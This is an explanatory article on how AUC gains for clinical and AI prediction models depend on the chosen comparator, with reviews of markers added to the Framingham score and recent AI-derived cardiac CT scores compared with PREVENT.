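# Do AI clinical prediction models improve on clinical risk factors alone? Choosing the comparison and reporting AUC gains

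## What an AUC gain is, and what a model can be compared with

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, called predictors, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Predictors can include age, blood pressure and medical scans. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has the condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen later, usually within a stated period such as ten years. Most older models are regression equations, which multiply each predictor by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. Many newer ones use machine learning methods, such as random forests and neural networks, which can fit more complicated patterns but generally need more data. Both kinds are meant to help doctors and patients decide about treatment or further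 tests.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and add that very few are in routine use. Anyone who proposes another model therefore has to argue that it predicts better than the existing ones. The usual evidence is a rise in the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

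The size of an AUC gain depends on the model used for comparison. *Prognostic Value of D-dimer in patients with acute coronary syndrome* tested whether a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving clots leave behind, helped to predict death after a procedure to open the coronary arteries. The study added D-dimer to several reference models in turn. The C-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that unfold over time, rose by 0.028 when D-dimer was added to the TIMI score, an established score for heart patients, and by 0.008 when it was added to a model of all the baseline variables. The blood test and the outcome were the same both times, so the larger gain depends on the TIMI score as much as on D-dimer.

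### Counting pairs

The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it. If every patient with the outcome is paired with every patient without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the patient with the outcome. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. AUC is short for area under the ROC curve, a graph that plots the share of patients with the outcome that the model flags against the share of patients without it that the model flags, at every possible cut-off. That area equals the share of correctly ranked pairs. Some papers call the AUC the AUROC or the c statistic.

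Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 to three patients who have the outcome, and 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to four who do not. Pairing each affected patient with each unaffected patient makes twelve pairs. The patient at 0.60 ranks above all four unaffected patients, the patient at 0.40 above three and the patient at 0.20 above two. Nine of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

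A second model, with one extra predictor, raises the third patient's predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.35 and leaves the other predictions unchanged. That patient now ranks above the unaffected patient at 0.30, so ten of the twelve pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 0.83. The AUC gain is the new model's AUC minus the comparator's AUC on the same patients, here 0.08.

The AUC can change only when a patient with the outcome and a patient without it switch order. If the second model had raised the third patient's predicted risk to 0.29, the AUC would have stayed at 0.75, even though that risk would have gone up by almost half. Raising the first patient from 0.60 to 0.95 would also have left the AUC unchanged, because no one had a higher predicted risk to begin with. With so few patients, a single switch changes the AUC a lot. In a study of 300 patients with the outcome and 3,000 without,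 there are 900,000 pairs, and a gain of 0.01 means that, on balance, 9,000 more of them are in the right order.

An AUC has no fixed meaning outside the group of patients it comes from. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point out that 0.8 might count as high in a field with strong predictors, while 0.6 might count as high where prediction is harder. They add that the AUC also depends on the mix of patients. Age separates many pairs of patients in a sample aged 30 to 80, but hardly any in a sample aged 60 to 65. A gain is therefore defined as a difference between AUCs measured on the same patients. If we subtract an old score's AUC in one country from a new model's AUC in another, part of the result is due to the difference between the two populations. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive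 AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against such comparisons altogether.

### What the AUC leaves out

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model predicts a 10% risk for each of a thousand people, about a hundred of them should have the condition. In the example above, the first model's seven probabilities add up to 2.15, so it predicts about two cases where there were three. Seven patients are far too few to judge calibration, but in large samples researchers divide the number of observed cases by this sum to get the observed-to-expected ratio.

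A model can rank patients well and still get the level of risk wrong. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women from outside the original study, its AUC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than it had predicted. They also imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. Women at extreme risk would then seem to need no major surgery, but the AUC would still be 0.91 because the women's order would not change. Recalibration corrects poor calibration by applying the same shift or stretch to all of a model's outputs to fit the local patients. It also keeps the ranking, so it cannot improve discrimination.

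Researchers disagree about whether the AUC suits rare outcomes. Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology*, consider it less reliable the more one group outnumbers the other. They prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of cases that a model catches with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Van Calster and colleagues find no reason to call the AUC misleading. They judged 32 performance measures by whether the true probabilities would get the best expected score, and by whether the measure either assesses statistical accuracy alone or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. Only F1 failed both criteria. Van Calster and colleagues seem to be right when two models are compared on the same patients. The AUC is based on pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, so the rarity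 of the outcome does not change what it measures, though the estimate is less precise when cases are few.

### Which patients the AUC comes from

The easiest way to get an AUC is to test a model on the same patients whose data were used to build it. The result, called apparent performance, tends to be too high because fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones. Collins and colleagues used data on 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 clinical trial to predict death within 28 days from 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. The AUC in the full data was 0.815. When they drew small samples and rebuilt the model in each, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average well above the true value.

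This affects AUC gains as well as single AUCs. A model with more weights to estimate can fit more noise, so the larger of two models tends to have better apparent performance even when the additional predictor is worthless. *Association of deep vein thrombosis with poststroke epilepsy after acute ischemic stroke*, for example, compares a clinical model with and without one extra predictor and states explicitly that the figures are apparent performance.

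Internal validation estimates how a model would perform in new patients from the same population. In cross-validation, researchers build the model on, for example, nine tenths of the data, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every tenth. In bootstrapping, they rebuild the model on many random resamples of the patients, measure how much each rebuilt model's AUC falls when they test it on the original data, and subtract the average fall from the apparent AUC. Randomly splitting the data once into development and test sets is also internal validation, although researchers often call the test set independent. External validation tests a finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. Riley and colleagues stress that this means applying the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting.

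A diabetes study by Grubb, Patel and colleagues, reported in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, illustrates these points. They built two models to identify adults with type 1 diabetes who need insulin early. One used age at diagnosis and body mass index, and the other added GAD antibodies, a marker of the immune attack that causes the disease. In the patients used to build the models, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.96, and bootstrapping showed almost no optimism in either. In patients from a separate study in Oxford, both AUCs were 0.04 lower, at 0.86 and 0.92, so the gain was still 0.06. Both models also overestimated risk in the patients they ranked highest, which could not be seen from the AUCs or the gain. The Oxford gain is not quite a comparison on the same people, because the first model was tested on 701 patients and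 the second on 657.

These two models are nested, meaning that the larger contains every predictor in the smaller plus at least one more. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* writes the established predictors as *X*, the new marker as *X\** and the model built from a given set of predictors as r(). Assessing added value means comparing r(*X*) with r(*X*, *X\**). Comparing r(*X*) with r(*X\**) would instead show whether the new marker predicts better than the established predictors. A marker can add something even if it predicts less well than they do, and can add little even if it predicts better. Nesting is useful because, if the modelling method stays the same, the two models differ only in the marker. However, the usual significance test for a difference between AUCs is unsuitable for nested models fitted to the same data.

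### The possible comparators

Researchers can compare a new model with anything from random guessing to an experienced doctor. The table lists these comparisons roughly from weakest to strongest, with clinicians last because their performance varies so much with the task.

| Comparator | What the researchers do | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Give everybody the same risk, or apply a trivial rule | Has the model learned anything at all? |
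| Strongest single predictor | Rank patients by one measurement | Is a model better than one good test? |
| Published score, unchanged | Apply the formula as its developers printed it | Could the new model replace the tool in use? |
| Published score, recalibrated | Correct its level and spread of risk for local patients | Would a local adjustment do instead of a new model? |
| Published score, refitted | Keep its predictors and estimate their weights afresh | Do the new data or the new algorithm add anything? |
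| Best simple model | Fit a careful regression to all the routine information available | Is the extra data or complexity necessary? |
| Clinicians' judgement | Ask clinicians to assess the same patients | Does the model improve on what doctors can already tell? |

Using no model, which means giving everyone the same risk, scores an AUC of 0.5 and is usually easy to beat. By other measures, trivial rules can seem to perform well. Isaksen and colleagues imagine a blind cardiologist who screens for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that about 2% of people have, by declaring a random 2% of them ill. The cardiologist is right 96.1% of the time. Other simple rules do predict well, because patients often stay as they are. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared models that forecast hospital patients' next recorded assessment with simple rules, one of which repeats the previous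 assessment. That rule was right for 96.19% of entries, or 94.04% after excluding entries that followed automatically from another answer. The models had no consistent advantage over such rules, but without the copying rule in the comparison, an accuracy of 95% would have looked like skill. The study covered only one hospital and one assessment form, and it does not conclude that the changes are unpredictable.

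Studies of new markers would do well to compare them more often with the single strongest predictor. *Markers of neutrophil activation and neutrophil extracellular traps* tested two markers of white-cell activity for diagnosing blood clots in the veins. Together the markers reached AUCs of 0.65 and 0.76 in two groups of patients. D-dimer, which hospitals already measure, reached 0.90 and 0.93 alone, and 0.90 and 0.94 with both markers added. The apparent rise from 0.93 to 0.94 is not a proper gain, because the first figure comes from 147 patients and the second from 61.

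Researchers who compare a new model with a published score must first choose the score. A 2016 systematic review found 363 prediction models for cardiovascular disease, according to *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models*, and guidelines endorse only a few. To support a claim that a new model should replace current practice, researchers have to compare it with a score that doctors in that setting use. Collins and colleagues cite a study by Collins and Altman, who tested QRISK2, a British heart-risk score, alongside the Framingham score, which the UK's guideline body recommended at the time. That study found that Framingham systematically overpredicted risk in men of all ages.

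An unchanged score is at a disadvantage, though, because its developers estimated its weights in other patients, often decades earlier, whereas the new model has usually learned from patients much like those in the test. A higher AUC for the new model does indicate that it would rank these patients better, but it doesn't explain why. The old score may use the right predictors and merely have outdated weights.

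Recalibration removes part of this handicap, but it doesn't change a published score's AUC as long as everyone's risk gets the same correction. A paper that reports only AUCs therefore cannot show whether recalibration would have been enough. The effect of recalibration appears in calibration and in measures of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs patients correctly flagged against false alarms.

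Refitting goes further by re-estimating the old predictors' weights on the new study's data, which can change how patients are ranked and therefore the AUC. Both models are then fitted to the same patients, so if the new model still has a higher AUC, the gain must come from additional predictors or a better way of combining them, rather than from fitting to the local population. However, a refitted comparator no longer represents current practice, because no doctor is using it.

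The best simple model may include routine information that the old score left out, and it can model the effect of age, for example, as a curve instead of a straight line. When it uses only history, examination and standard laboratory tests, it is also the most demanding clinical-only baseline. Regression can be hard to outperform. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared methods for predicting when one of several possible events will happen. The simpler regression methods were frequently competitive with machine learning and needed far less computing, though machine learning tended to show more promise on the larger datasets. The benchmark also showed that the criterion researchers use to tune the models can change which one ranks first, so they need to build the baseline as carefully as the model they are testing.

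Comparison with clinicians is the most intuitive and probably the hardest to do fairly. Isaksen and colleagues consider it worthwhile only where medicine relies on human experts for the task. They see more sense in comparing an algorithm with cardiologists at classifying heart rhythms than with radiologists at detecting structural heart abnormalities on a chest X-ray, because the standard way to find those abnormalities is for a cardiologist to read an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease* (van Smeden, Heinze and colleagues, 2022) adds that doctors should work under realistic time limits with all the information they would normally have, which may include the output of existing models, and that researchers should score doctor and model on the same scale. It cites a 2019 review of deep learning for medical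 images in which only 17% of studies had compared the algorithm with health professionals on data not used to train it.

It may be easier for an AI model to outperform an unaided doctor than a good regression. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* reports that earlier studies found models' estimates of risk to be more accurate and less variable than subjective ones.

### Three claims in one number

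Papers that report a gain tend to make one of three claims, and often all three at once without separating them.

One claim is that new data, such as a blood marker, a scan or a gene, add information missing from the clinical record. To test it, researchers hold the modelling method fixed and compare a model with the new data to the same model without them. *Serial plasma proenkephalin A 119–159 and dipeptidyl peptidase 3 after cardiac arrest* describes such a test of two blood markers in people who had survived a cardiac arrest. The clinical reference model already had an AUC of 0.89 to 0.90, and adding the markers did not significantly improve discrimination, though it might easily have appeared to with a weaker reference model. The researchers infer that the markers largely repeat information already in the clinical variables.

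Another claim is that a new algorithm predicts better from the same data. This comparison keeps the predictors and patients fixed and changes the method, for example from regression to a neural network. A higher AUC here does not show whether any particular test or scan improves prediction.

The last claim is that a new tool beats the one in use. The comparator is then the published score as doctors apply it, or the doctors themselves. This claim matters most to a hospital deciding what to buy, but it is the least informative about causes. Van Smeden and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model meant to add to existing tests and one meant to replace a model already in use.

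A hypothetical example shows how a single AUC gain can combine three effects. Suppose a published score has an AUC of 0.70 in a new group of patients. Refitting its weights raises the AUC to 0.73, adding scan measurements to the refitted regression raises it to 0.76, and giving the same inputs to a neural network raises it to 0.77. A paper that reports only the first and last AUCs could claim that artificial intelligence with imaging improves the AUC by 0.07, although 0.03 came from refitting the weights, 0.03 from the scan and 0.01 from the neural network. The split might differ if the researchers changed the algorithm before adding the scan, since a flexible method may gain more from a scan than from a short list of risk factors. Readers can't work out any split unless the paper also reports results for the intermediate models.

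### Published advice on baselines

Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, ask researchers to compare a new model with three baselines: an uninformed guess, the standard statistical method for that kind of question, and the method clinicians currently prefer, which may be a diagnosis, a laboratory test or an existing model. They warn of "weak comparator" bias, in which researchers exaggerate the benefit of machine learning by comparing it with poorly built statistical models or by leaving out the approach in current use. They add that comparisons with standard regression are often unfair, usually in machine learning's favour. They do not require the new model to outperform current practice, because it might have other merits, such as working for patients about whom less is known. They also question whether small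 gains are worthwhile. In a Google study that used deep learning to predict deaths, readmissions and length of stay, the AUC was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Vollmer and colleagues ask whether so small a gain justifies the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The 2025 cardiology guidance by Isaksen and colleagues is more specific. They treat it as a minimum requirement that machine learning should add performance over traditional methods, and they want every study to include at least one reference model without machine learning. Where the new model works from a list of predictors, the reference should get the same predictors from the same patients. The method depends on the outcome:

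- logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome
- Cox or Poisson regression, or another suitable survival model, for the time until an event
- linear regression for a continuous quantity

This is a clean test of the algorithm claim, since nothing but the method changes.

This comparison is not available for a neural network that reads a raw signal, such as the full trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG), because an ordinary regression cannot take the trace as input. Isaksen and colleagues recommend using common, readily available markers instead. A network that predicts death from an ECG should be compared with a Cox regression built on heart rate, the QT interval (a measure of the heart's electrical recovery), the shape of the T wave, age, sex and other factors that affect both survival and the ECG. That is a much stronger comparison than age and sex alone. It still combines two of the claims,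 because the network has both more data and a different method, and a gain over the markers could come from either.

Isaksen and colleagues also allow established clinical scores as references where relevant, and cite a study of atrial fibrillation risk that used three of them. Neither they nor Vollmer and colleagues, in their three baselines, specify whether researchers should apply such a score unchanged or refit it first. Comparing a new model with the unchanged score tests it as a replacement for current practice, whereas refitting the score first tests the new data or algorithm.

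Recent reviews of whole fields instead give priority to comparing existing models with each other. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* reports that over 90% of the models it reviewed had never been externally validated, and calls for head-to-head tests, recalibration and the extension of existing models with new predictors. For high blood pressure, *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* similarly recommends validating an existing model in the setting where doctors will use it, recalibrating it if necessary, and building a new one only if it still performs poorly or lacks a locally important predictor.

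## New markers added to the Framingham heart-risk score

The Framingham risk score estimates a person's chance of developing coronary heart disease within ten years. It comes from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, since 1948. The 1998 version combines age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. It is meant for people without known heart disease, and it predicts heart attacks, angina, coronary insufficiency (prolonged chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) and deaths from coronary disease.

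Doctors used such estimates to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. Ioannidis and Tzoulaki, in *What Makes a Good Predictor?* (2010), summarise the practice of the time as treating people whose ten-year risk was above 20%, not treating those below 10%, and regarding everyone in between as a grey zone. A marker that could show which people in the grey zone to treat would be useful, and there were many candidates. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, attributes their number to newly discovered biological mechanisms, genetic markers and laboratory assays. The Framingham score was the obvious baseline for testing them because researchers had validated it widely and it needed only routine measurements.

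### What 79 studies did with the score

By September 2009, 1,908 articles had cited the 1998 paper. Tzoulaki, Liberopoulos and Ioannidis, in *Assessment of Claims of Improved Prediction Beyond the Framingham Risk Score* (2009), searched all of them for studies that followed people over time and compared the score alone with the score plus other predictors. They found 79 studies, which tested 86 different predictors in 192 analyses. These predictors included blood proteins, genes, coronary calcium, optimism and job loss. In 63 of the studies (80%), the researchers claimed that at least one addition improved prediction.

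Most of these studies did not use the score as its developers intended. Tzoulaki and colleagues judged that 49 studies (62%) calculated or used it improperly, 41 (52%) did not examine coronary heart disease, and 33 (42%) clearly included many people for whom it was not designed.

Studies misused the score in several ways. Five left out diabetes and five left out HDL cholesterol. If the baseline omits diabetes and a new marker tends to be high in people with diabetes, some of the marker's apparent improvement comes from information that doctors already had. In one study an automatic selection procedure removed every Framingham variable from the final model. Another 19 studies calculated the score and then divided it into bands, so that people with risks of 11% and 19% might count as equal. Three excluded people because of their scores, which narrows the range of risk and makes the remaining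 people harder to rank.

Changing the outcome also weakens the baseline. The score's weights reflect how strongly each factor predicts coronary disease. If researchers use the score to predict stroke, those weights may be wrong, while the new marker's weight is estimated from the stroke data. Tzoulaki and colleagues call such a baseline a "straw-man" model, which even a mediocre marker can improve. Using the wrong population causes similar problems. Eighteen studies included people who already had coronary disease, in whom the usual risk factors may predict less well because almost all of them have those factors. Follow-up was also often short, averaging ten years or more in only 23 studies.

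Some studies also made choices that favoured the marker without changing the baseline model. Fifteen studies tried a marker in more than one form, for example as a continuous measurement and as high versus low, but reported the best fit or an AUC for only one form. When several forms are tried, one is likely to look good by chance. Testing several subgroups carries the same risk. In 25 studies the researchers claimed better prediction in one group of patients than in others, but only seven studies tested whether prediction differed between the groups.

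Tzoulaki and colleagues then checked whether these features were associated with larger AUC gains. Only 29 studies reported AUCs both with and without the new predictor, for a total of 88 pairs. The table shows the median gain for each kind of analysis.

| Feature of the analysis | Baseline AUC and gain if yes | Baseline AUC and gain if no | P value for the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score calculated and used as proposed | 0.66, gain 0.017 | 0.77, gain 0.007 | 0.10 |
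| Outcome was coronary heart disease | 0.77, gain 0.006 | 0.70, gain 0.010 | 0.12 |
| Population suited to the score | 0.74, gain 0.010 | 0.74, gain 0.007 | 0.98 |
| Marker modelled in several ways, one AUC reported | 0.64, gain 0.020 | 0.77, gain 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Regression adequately documented | 0.77, gain 0.003 | 0.69, gain 0.016 | below 0.001 |
| AUC analysis adequately documented | 0.77, gain 0.002 | 0.72, gain 0.010 | 0.009 |

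In the first row, studies that used the score properly unexpectedly had a lower baseline AUC and, if anything, a larger gain from the new marker. This is probably because "improper use" covers changes with opposite effects. Cutting the score into bands weakens it, but 23 studies did not calculate the score and instead entered roughly the same risk factors into their own models. This effectively refits the score, which tends to raise the baseline AUC and leave less for a marker to add. Some studies also added risk factors such as obesity or triglycerides, which would strengthen the baseline further.

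The evidence of bias is therefore stronger for some flaws than for others. Selective modelling and poor documentation were associated with significantly larger gains. Using the wrong outcome was associated with a weaker baseline, as expected, but the difference in gains could easily be due to chance. Using the wrong population made no visible difference. These comparisons are all rough because one study could contribute many of the 88 pairs.

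### Larger gains over weaker baselines

In every row of the table where the two baseline AUCs differ, the gain is larger over the weaker baseline. Across all 88 pairs, Tzoulaki and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the AUC of the Framingham score and the gain from adding a predictor. The AUC rose by 0.05 or more only where the Framingham score alone had an AUC of 0.72 or less.

Part of such a correlation could be an artefact, because a baseline AUC that is too low by chance makes the gain too high. To allow for this, Tzoulaki and colleagues also correlated the gain with the average of the AUCs with and without the new predictor, which removes most of the problem. The correlation weakened only to −0.47.

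They suggest three explanations: chance, real differences between the studies, and biases that made the score perform badly. They compare these biases to drug trials in which a treatment looks better because the comparison drug doesn't work. But some of the pattern would appear even if every study were perfect, because of how the AUC behaves.

### Why the same marker adds less to a better score

Suppose that a baseline score has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in people who get the disease and another in people who do not. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the average is higher by *d* in those who get the disease. If we pick one person at random from each group, the difference between their scores is also normal, with a mean of *d* and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

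AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A *d* of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, and a *d* of about 1.19 gives an AUC of 0.80.

Now add a marker that also has a standard deviation of 1 in each group and is higher by *m* in people who get the disease. Assume that within each group the marker is unrelated to the baseline score. The best combination weights each by its own separation, which gives *d* × score + *m* × marker. The average of this sum differs between the groups by *d*² + *m*², and its variance within each group is also *d*² + *m*². Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the new separation, √(*d*² + *m*²), and so:

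new AUC = Φ(√(*d*² + *m*²) / √2)

Take a marker with *m* = 0.5. On its own it has an AUC of 0.638, and each rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of disease by about 1.65. That multiplier stays the same whatever the baseline, but the AUC gain does not:

| Baseline AUC | Separation before | Separation after | New AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.638 | 0.138 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.668 | 0.068 |
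| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.736 | 0.036 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 0.819 | 0.019 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 1.88 | 0.908 | 0.008 |

The gain shrinks for two reasons. First, separations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding a separation of 0.5 to a large one barely increases the total. Second, as the AUC approaches 1, most pairs are already in the right order, so the same increase in separation corrects fewer pairs.

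The formula can also be used to calculate how high a new marker's own AUC must be to produce a given gain. To add 0.05 to a baseline AUC of 0.70, an independent marker needs an AUC of about 0.66 on its own. Over a baseline of 0.80 it needs 0.73, and over 0.90 it needs 0.85, which would make it a better predictor than most complete heart-risk scores. So it's not surprising that Tzoulaki and colleagues found no gains of 0.05 over the stronger baselines.

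Real scores are rarely exactly normal, and researchers have to estimate the weights. But Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, found the same pattern in a large set of logistic regression simulations. The gain in AUC was larger when the marker had a higher odds ratio or was more common, and smaller when the original model was more accurate. Results from actual cohorts look similar. *Classical and Novel Biomarkers for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in the United States* tabulates studies of blood markers, and most of the gains are about 0.01 or less. The two largest gains, from 0.69 to 0.75 in a group of Swedish men and from 0.67 to 0.70 in another study, started from two of the lowest baselines, but in both cases researchers added at least three markers at once.

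### Markers that overlap with the baseline

Few markers are unrelated to the existing risk factors. People with high blood pressure tend to have more calcium in their arteries, for example, so part of what a calcium scan shows is already in the score. If *r* is the correlation between marker and score within each group, the square of the new separation becomes:

*d*² + (*m* − *rd*)² / (1 − *r*²)

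The term *rd* is the part of the marker's difference between the groups that the baseline score already accounts for. With a baseline AUC of 0.80 and *m* = 0.5, the gain in AUC is 0.019 when the correlation *r* is 0, 0.006 when *r* is 0.2, and zero when *r* is about 0.42, even though the marker alone would still have an AUC of 0.638. A negative correlation increases the gain, to 0.040 when *r* is −0.2.

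But more overlap does not always mean a smaller gain. At a correlation of 0.8, the formula again gives 0.040, because the marker helps mainly by correcting errors in the baseline score. Correlations this strong are probably uncommon for new heart markers, but they show that correlation alone is not enough to tell whether a marker is redundant.

*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* gives AUCs for hypothetical populations with two predictors whose separations are 0.5 and 1.0. The AUC was 0.770 when the correlation between the predictors was 0.2, 0.777 when it was 0.1 and 0.795 when it was −0.1. The formula gives the same values.

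The best-known attempt to set benchmarks for gains, *Interpreting Incremental Value of Markers Added to Risk Prediction Models* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2012), assumed that new predictors were unrelated to the established ones, both among people with the disease and among people without it. A reply in the same journal, *Further insight into the incremental value of new markers* (2012), examined more general cases and found that some of the conclusions applied only to the scenarios in the first paper. The gains in the table above likewise apply only to an independent marker and don't predict what a typical blood test will add.

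### Coronary calcium over several baselines

The most studied addition to the Framingham score is the coronary calcium score, which measures calcified plaque in the heart's arteries on a CT scan. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* (Pang, Pilkington and colleagues, 2018) covered 35 studies, with 206,663 patients in total, that had added this or a related CT measurement to the Framingham score. In all 35, the researchers concluded that at least one CT marker was useful in some way. The median baseline AUC was 0.68 and the median gain was 0.06, much larger than the gains in the 2009 review. Gains tended to be smaller when the baseline AUC was higher, with a correlation of −0.46 over 76 pairs of AUCs.

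Pang and colleagues also counted how many components of the score each study had added, dropped or redefined. Where the changes were major, the median baseline AUC was 0.64 and the median gain was 0.07. Where they were minor, the baseline was 0.70 and the gain 0.05. The AUCs after adding the CT marker were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.76, so the larger gains came mostly from a lower starting point. Tzoulaki and colleagues found the opposite for improper use of the score, but the two reviews measured different things. Pang and colleagues did not look at whether researchers had re-estimated the weights, and re-estimation probably strengthened many of the baselines in the earlier review. Pang and colleagues found no significant effect of using a different outcome or population.

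A marker tested against a weak baseline may still be useful. In a 2010 study by Polonsky and colleagues, which Ioannidis and Tzoulaki praise as well designed, the baseline AUC was 0.76, and adding the calcium score still raised it by 0.05. The baseline used most of the Framingham factors plus ancestry, but not the published weights, so the study is better evidence on whether calcium adds information than on how much it improves on the official score.

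Ferket, van Kempen and colleagues (2014) estimated what four markers would add in the general US population in *Predictive Value of Updating Framingham Risk Scores with Novel Risk Markers*. They used risk factor data from 3,736 adults in a national survey, filled in missing scan results using data from a Dutch study, and simulated who would have a heart attack or stroke. The Framingham score alone had an AUC of 0.82. Coronary artery calcium raised it by 0.02, while C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), the thickness of the carotid artery wall and the ratio of ankle to arm blood pressure each added 0.00 after rounding. The AUC of 0.82 may be too high, because the simulation generated events from an updated version of the same Framingham equation.

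The three markers that added nothing to the AUC are all associated with heart disease. In the evidence that Ferket and colleagues used, each standard deviation increase in C-reactive protein was associated with a 22% higher rate of coronary events, after adjusting for the usual risk factors. If we treat that rate ratio as an odds ratio, the formula for an independent marker gives an AUC gain of about 0.003 over a baseline of 0.82. A gain that rounds to zero is therefore about what we should expect from a real but modest association.

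Some of the gains, though, were small because the markers added little information, not just because they were measured by AUC. We would expect an independent marker with an AUC of only 0.57 by itself to raise a baseline AUC of 0.77 by 0.007. Many of the markers in the 2009 review must have been either about that weak or largely redundant. A marker with *m* = 0.5 would have added about 0.03 to the review's median baseline of 0.74.

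### AI-derived markers and the PREVENT equations

The Framingham score is no longer the standard comparator. In the United States, the pooled cohort equations followed in 2013, and then PREVENT. Researchers derived PREVENT from data on more than six million people and added kidney function to the traditional factors, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. The 2026 US cholesterol guideline recommends PREVENT. British guidelines use QRISK3, a successor to QRISK2.

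In the American Heart Association statement *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models, Biomarkers*, Khan, Greenland and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to start from the most contemporary or well-accepted model for the outcome they are studying. If no such model exists, they recommend entering blood pressure, cholesterol and similar factors as continuous measurements, because categories can understate their contribution. They also recommend reporting the gain with a confidence interval instead of a P value. In their example, adding the calcium score to the pooled cohort equations raised the AUC by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.13).

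The same scan appears to add much less to PREVENT. In Huang and colleagues' study of 6,098 adults, summarised in HealthDay's *Addition of CAC to PREVENT-ASCVD Equations May Improve Predictive Utility* (2026), PREVENT had an AUC of 0.73 and the calcium score added 0.02. The baseline AUC cannot fully explain the smaller gain, because Polonsky and colleagues found a larger gain starting from a higher AUC. The outcomes may explain some of the difference. Polonsky and colleagues predicted coronary disease, whereas the PREVENT equation in the newer study also covers stroke, and Ferket and colleagues found no association between coronary calcium and stroke in the studies they pooled.

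Even so, the scan separated people whom PREVENT had put in the same category. Among those at borderline risk, 1.9% of people with no calcium had a heart attack, stroke or similar event over ten years, compared with 14.3% of those with a calcium score of 300 or more. NEJM Clinician defines borderline risk as 3% to just under 5% and high risk as 10% or more, so the first group's rate was below the borderline range and the second group's was in the high-risk range. The AUC probably changed little because few borderline patients have that much calcium. These results don't show that scanning everyone would prevent heart attacks. A trial described in AlphaGalileo's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) found no difference in major cardiovascular events between using calcium and using risk factors to decide who starts statins, although there were too few events for a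 firm answer.

Researchers are now using AI to extract other measurements from the same scans. Mayo Clinic's *Including AI-derived heart fat measurement improves accuracy of cardiovascular disease risk prediction* describes the most direct test of an added marker. The investigators used AI to measure the fat around the heart and added it to both PREVENT and the calcium score. Long-term prediction improved significantly, especially in people at low risk. Because the comparison includes the calcium score, the improvement can't be due to information doctors already get from reading the scan in the usual way.

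Other studies compare an AI score with PREVENT instead of adding to it. In *Aortic and Cardiac Structure From Routine CT Predict Cardiovascular Risk Beyond PREVENT* (2026), Oo, Jung and colleagues built a score from the size and shape of the heart and aorta on chest CT scans. In 14,577 patients from outside the development data, its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for PREVENT. PREVENT did much better in its initial US validation, reaching 0.794 in women and 0.757 in men, according to *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction*. It may perform worse in people who have a chest CT as part of their medical care, because they differ from the general population. But the difference of 0.05 is weak evidence of what the AI score would add where PREVENT works well. The comparison with calcium is more informative. Calcium alone also had an AUC of 0.66, and combining it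 with the AI score raised the AUC to 0.69.

*CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (Gabriel, Kittisut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. CARDINAL is a neural network that summarises a whole heart scan as a list of numbers, which a second model uses to predict events. CARDINAL's AUC at ten years was 0.866, compared with 0.666 for PREVENT. This comparison has several of the problems found in the 2009 review. The outcome included deaths from any cause and procedures to open or bypass blocked arteries, neither of which PREVENT aims to predict. Khan and colleagues note that PREVENT's developers deliberately left out such procedures because their use varies so much across the United States.

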